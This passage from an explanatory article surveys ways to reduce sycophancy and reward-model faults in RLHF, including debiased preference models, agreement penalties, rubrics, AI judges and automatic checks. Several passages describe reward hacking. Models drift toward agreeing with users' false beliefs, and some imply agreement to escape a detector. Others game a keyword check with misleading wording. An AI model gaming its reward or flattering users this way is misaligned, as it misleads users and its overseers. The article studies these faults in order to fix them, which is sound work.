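Yang and colleagues split the hidden state into two shorter lists of numbers and calculate the score from the first list alone. A second network reconstructs the original hidden state from both lists, which stops the model from discarding information. A third learns to use the second list to predict which answer people chose, while the language model is trained to make that prediction harder. Anything that helps predict people's choices should therefore end up in the first list, and incidental features such as length in the second.

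The behaviour model trained with PPO on this preference model solved 74.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 67.8% for the one trained on the standard preference model. In open-ended conversation, a language model acting as judge preferred the first model's answers 54.8% of the time and the second's 12.1% of the time, and the rest were ties.

The researchers also deliberately introduced a blind spot by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it to chosen and rejected answers at random. Adding the phrase lowered the accuracy of a standard preference model by 11.4 percentage points, but lowered that of the new model by only 1.7 points.

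That result is encouraging but hard to explain. When only one answer in a training pair had the phrase, people chose that answer about 94% of the time. The phrase therefore predicted people's choices very well, and the method's stated aim gives no reason to leave it out of the score.

Duan and colleagues use a Bayesian method that treats the quantities behind the score as uncertain and initially assumes that most of them are close to zero. The model describes each answer by the non-negative strengths of many factors. To score an answer, it multiplies each strength by a weight that is the same for every answer and adds up the results. A factor keeps a large weight only if the labels provide enough evidence for it.

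The method was tested on pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score was 0.488 for a standard model and 0.123 for the new method. But a score that depends less on length can still be wrong. Accuracy over all levels of difficulty rose only from 57.3% to 60.4%, and the published figures imply about 36% on these hardest pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

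Two experts then compared answers from a behaviour model trained with the new method with answers from the model it started from. They preferred the trained model on 51% of 50 pairs and the original on 31%. The experts didn't evaluate behaviour models trained on other preference models' scores, so their judgments don't show how much the new design contributed. The researchers did compare the trained model with such models on standard benchmarks, with mixed results.

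Both methods use the biased labels themselves to learn which features are incidental. If labellers choose a response because it is warm, warmth is a cause of their choice, and a preference model that identifies causes correctly will keep rewarding it. These methods can remove features that merely accompany what labellers wanted, but they can't detect when labellers wanted the wrong thing.

### New comparisons on the latest answers

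As training changes the behaviour model, it writes answers unlike those in the original comparisons. Collecting new labels on its latest answers keeps the preference model accurate on the answers it now has to score. At β = 0.5, for example, A and B make up 97% of the Great Wall answers after training. If developers pair these answers at random, 41% of the pairs compare A with B, up from 24% before training.

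The evidence that further rounds of labelling help is mostly indirect. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, preference models ranked the behaviour model's answers more accurately if they had trained on such answers. Malik and colleagues saw poor PPO results when the preference model's training prompts didn't match those used in PPO, which also suggests that preference models work better when their training data resembles what they will score. Neither experiment compared one round of labelling with several at equal cost, so neither shows how much a further round helps.

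New labels correct a fault only if labellers can recognise it. If 62% of them still choose A over B, every round confirms the error. Random sampling can also miss the most informative answer. If the behaviour model writes D once in 8,500 answers, 10,000 new comparisons will include it only two or three times. Developers could instead instruct the model to write a warm correction and pair it with A, so that the labelling budget goes to the question the old comparisons didn't answer.

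### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

When developers know about a fault, they can subtract a penalty from the score of every answer that shows it. The penalty must be large enough to correct the fault without distorting the model's other behaviour. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model agree with false beliefs more often.

They consider all behaviour models that agree with the user's false belief no more often than the reference model does. Among these, they look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the usual optimum. They proved that it is the optimum for a corrected score,

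r(x, y) − λ · g(x, y)

where g is 1 if the answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The size of λ follows from the earlier result that training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, the average of exp(r/β) among agreeing answers divided by the average among correcting ones. The penalty divides m₁ by exp(λ/β). For the odds to stay the same, exp(λ/β) must equal m₁/m₀, so

λ = β · ln( m₁ / m₀ )

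If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already makes agreement rarer and no penalty is needed.

For the Great Wall answers at β = 0.5, m₁ is 7.39 and m₀ is 1.71, which gives a penalty of 0.73. The score of A drops from 1 to 0.27, and the optimum changes as follows:

| | A (warm, false) | B (polite, true) | C (curt, true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Optimum without the penalty | 65% | 32% | 3% |
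| Optimum with the penalty | 30% | 64% | 6% |

Training still replaces the curt correction with the polite one, because the penalty doesn't affect the choice between B and C. The right penalty depends on the strength of training. It is 0.82 at β = 1 and 0.64 at β = 0.25.

The corrected model still agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, because the correction was meant only to prevent an increase. The penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, or it would discourage the model from agreeing with people who are right, so someone has to know which beliefs are false. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation in a large training run. Shapira and colleagues therefore suggest one penalty that prevents an increase on average, though agreement could still rise on the prompts where the preference model favours it most.

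To apply the penalty, developers also need to detect agreement automatically. They could use a language model as a judge, a small trained classifier, or a probe on a model's internal activity. According to Shapira and colleagues, Papadatos and Freedman showed in 2024 that subtracting such an agreement signal from the score reduces sycophancy in best-of-N sampling.

A detector also has blind spots. Suppose that a tenth of the A answers imply, without stating, that the Wall is visible, and the detector misses them. With the same penalty of 0.73, total agreement rises from 30% to 36%. Implied agreement now makes up about a third of that total, because training favours answers that escape the penalty.

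Shapira and colleagues have not trained a behaviour model with their minimal penalty. They think reducing sycophancy is fairly easy with a reliable detector, and that the more important open question is how much doing so would worsen the model's other qualities.

### Written rubrics

The remedies described so far keep human comparisons and try to correct what the preference model learns from them. Developers can also replace the comparisons with feedback from explicit rules or other models. Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy reflects what people prefer and isn't a malfunction of the preference model, and they take this as support for such feedback.

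A rubric is a written list of criteria with points for each. Suppose a rubric gives 2 points for stating that the Wall can't be seen from the Moon and 1 point for a friendly or polite tone. A scores 1, B scores 3 and C scores 2. At β = 0.5 the optimum would give A about 1% of the time, compared with 65% under the labellers' preferences.

This works because whoever wrote the rubric knew the facts. An author who shared the misconception would have rewarded A, and the mistake would have affected the grading of every answer to the prompt. A general criterion such as "the answer is accurate" avoids this, but then the grader, usually a language model, must check the facts. When Malik and colleagues used rubrics and GPT-4o to grade answers for the safety part of their benchmark, they still checked every example by hand. A rubric also leaves out whatever its author didn't think of.

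### AI judges

A language model can compare answers far more cheaply than people can, and may draw on more knowledge than a hurried labeller. It can also produce an explanation of its choice that developers can inspect. Lai and colleagues examined such explanations from two language models acting as judges, and used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter behaviour model.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
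|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Correct verdicts on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Correct verdicts on Chatbot Arena votes | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Share of correct HelpSteer3 verdicts with unsound reasons | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Behaviour model after training | Kept improving | Collapsed |

The failure showed up in the judges' explanations but not in the benchmarks or in the judges' scores, which rose steadily in both runs. For someone whose presentation had gone badly, one judge rightly preferred a comforting reply, but gave its bulleted list as the reason. A behaviour model trained by such a judge could learn to write lists instead of offering comfort.

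Training a judge only to reach correct verdicts can make its reasoning worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts that had unsound reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they rewarded it only if both the verdict and the reason were right, accuracy reached 76.3% and that share fell to 29.2%. Behaviour models trained with the improved judges also did better.

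Gemini 3 Pro, another language model, wrote the reference explanations and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. A judge trained this way could learn Gemini's blind spots and score well for repeating them. A sound explanation also doesn't prove that the judge reached its verdict for that reason.

Small changes in wording can also change judges' rankings. Zhou and Li asked a 235-billion-parameter language model to rank four answers under three paraphrases of the same prompt. The model was about as accurate on pairs as the best ordinary preference model, but it gave the same ranking all three times for only 16% of the items, compared with 58% for the preference model. Judges can also have stronger biases than people, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found with flattery.

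### Automatic checks

A warm tone doesn't affect the result when a program checks a response by running its code or comparing its final answer with a known solution. If the program makes a mistake, developers can read it, find the fault and correct it, which is much harder with a neural network.

Shang and colleagues still treat such checks as imperfect substitutes for the real goal. Checks on mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and can fail to recognise a correct answer written in an unexpected form. Unit tests cover only some of the inputs a program might receive. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, rewarding programs for passing two simple tests hardly made them more correct.

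Adding detail to a check doesn't always help. Shang and colleagues found that giving partial credit for partly correct solutions can harm training when the behaviour model is much more likely to write partly correct solutions than complete ones. Training then settles on the partial solutions, as in their earlier example of the mediocre answer.

Checks are also hard to write for ordinary conversation. A program could scan answers about the Great Wall for the words "not visible", but a behaviour model could then get full marks by saying that the Wall is not visible from the Moon on cloudy nights, which falsely implies that it is visible on clear ones.
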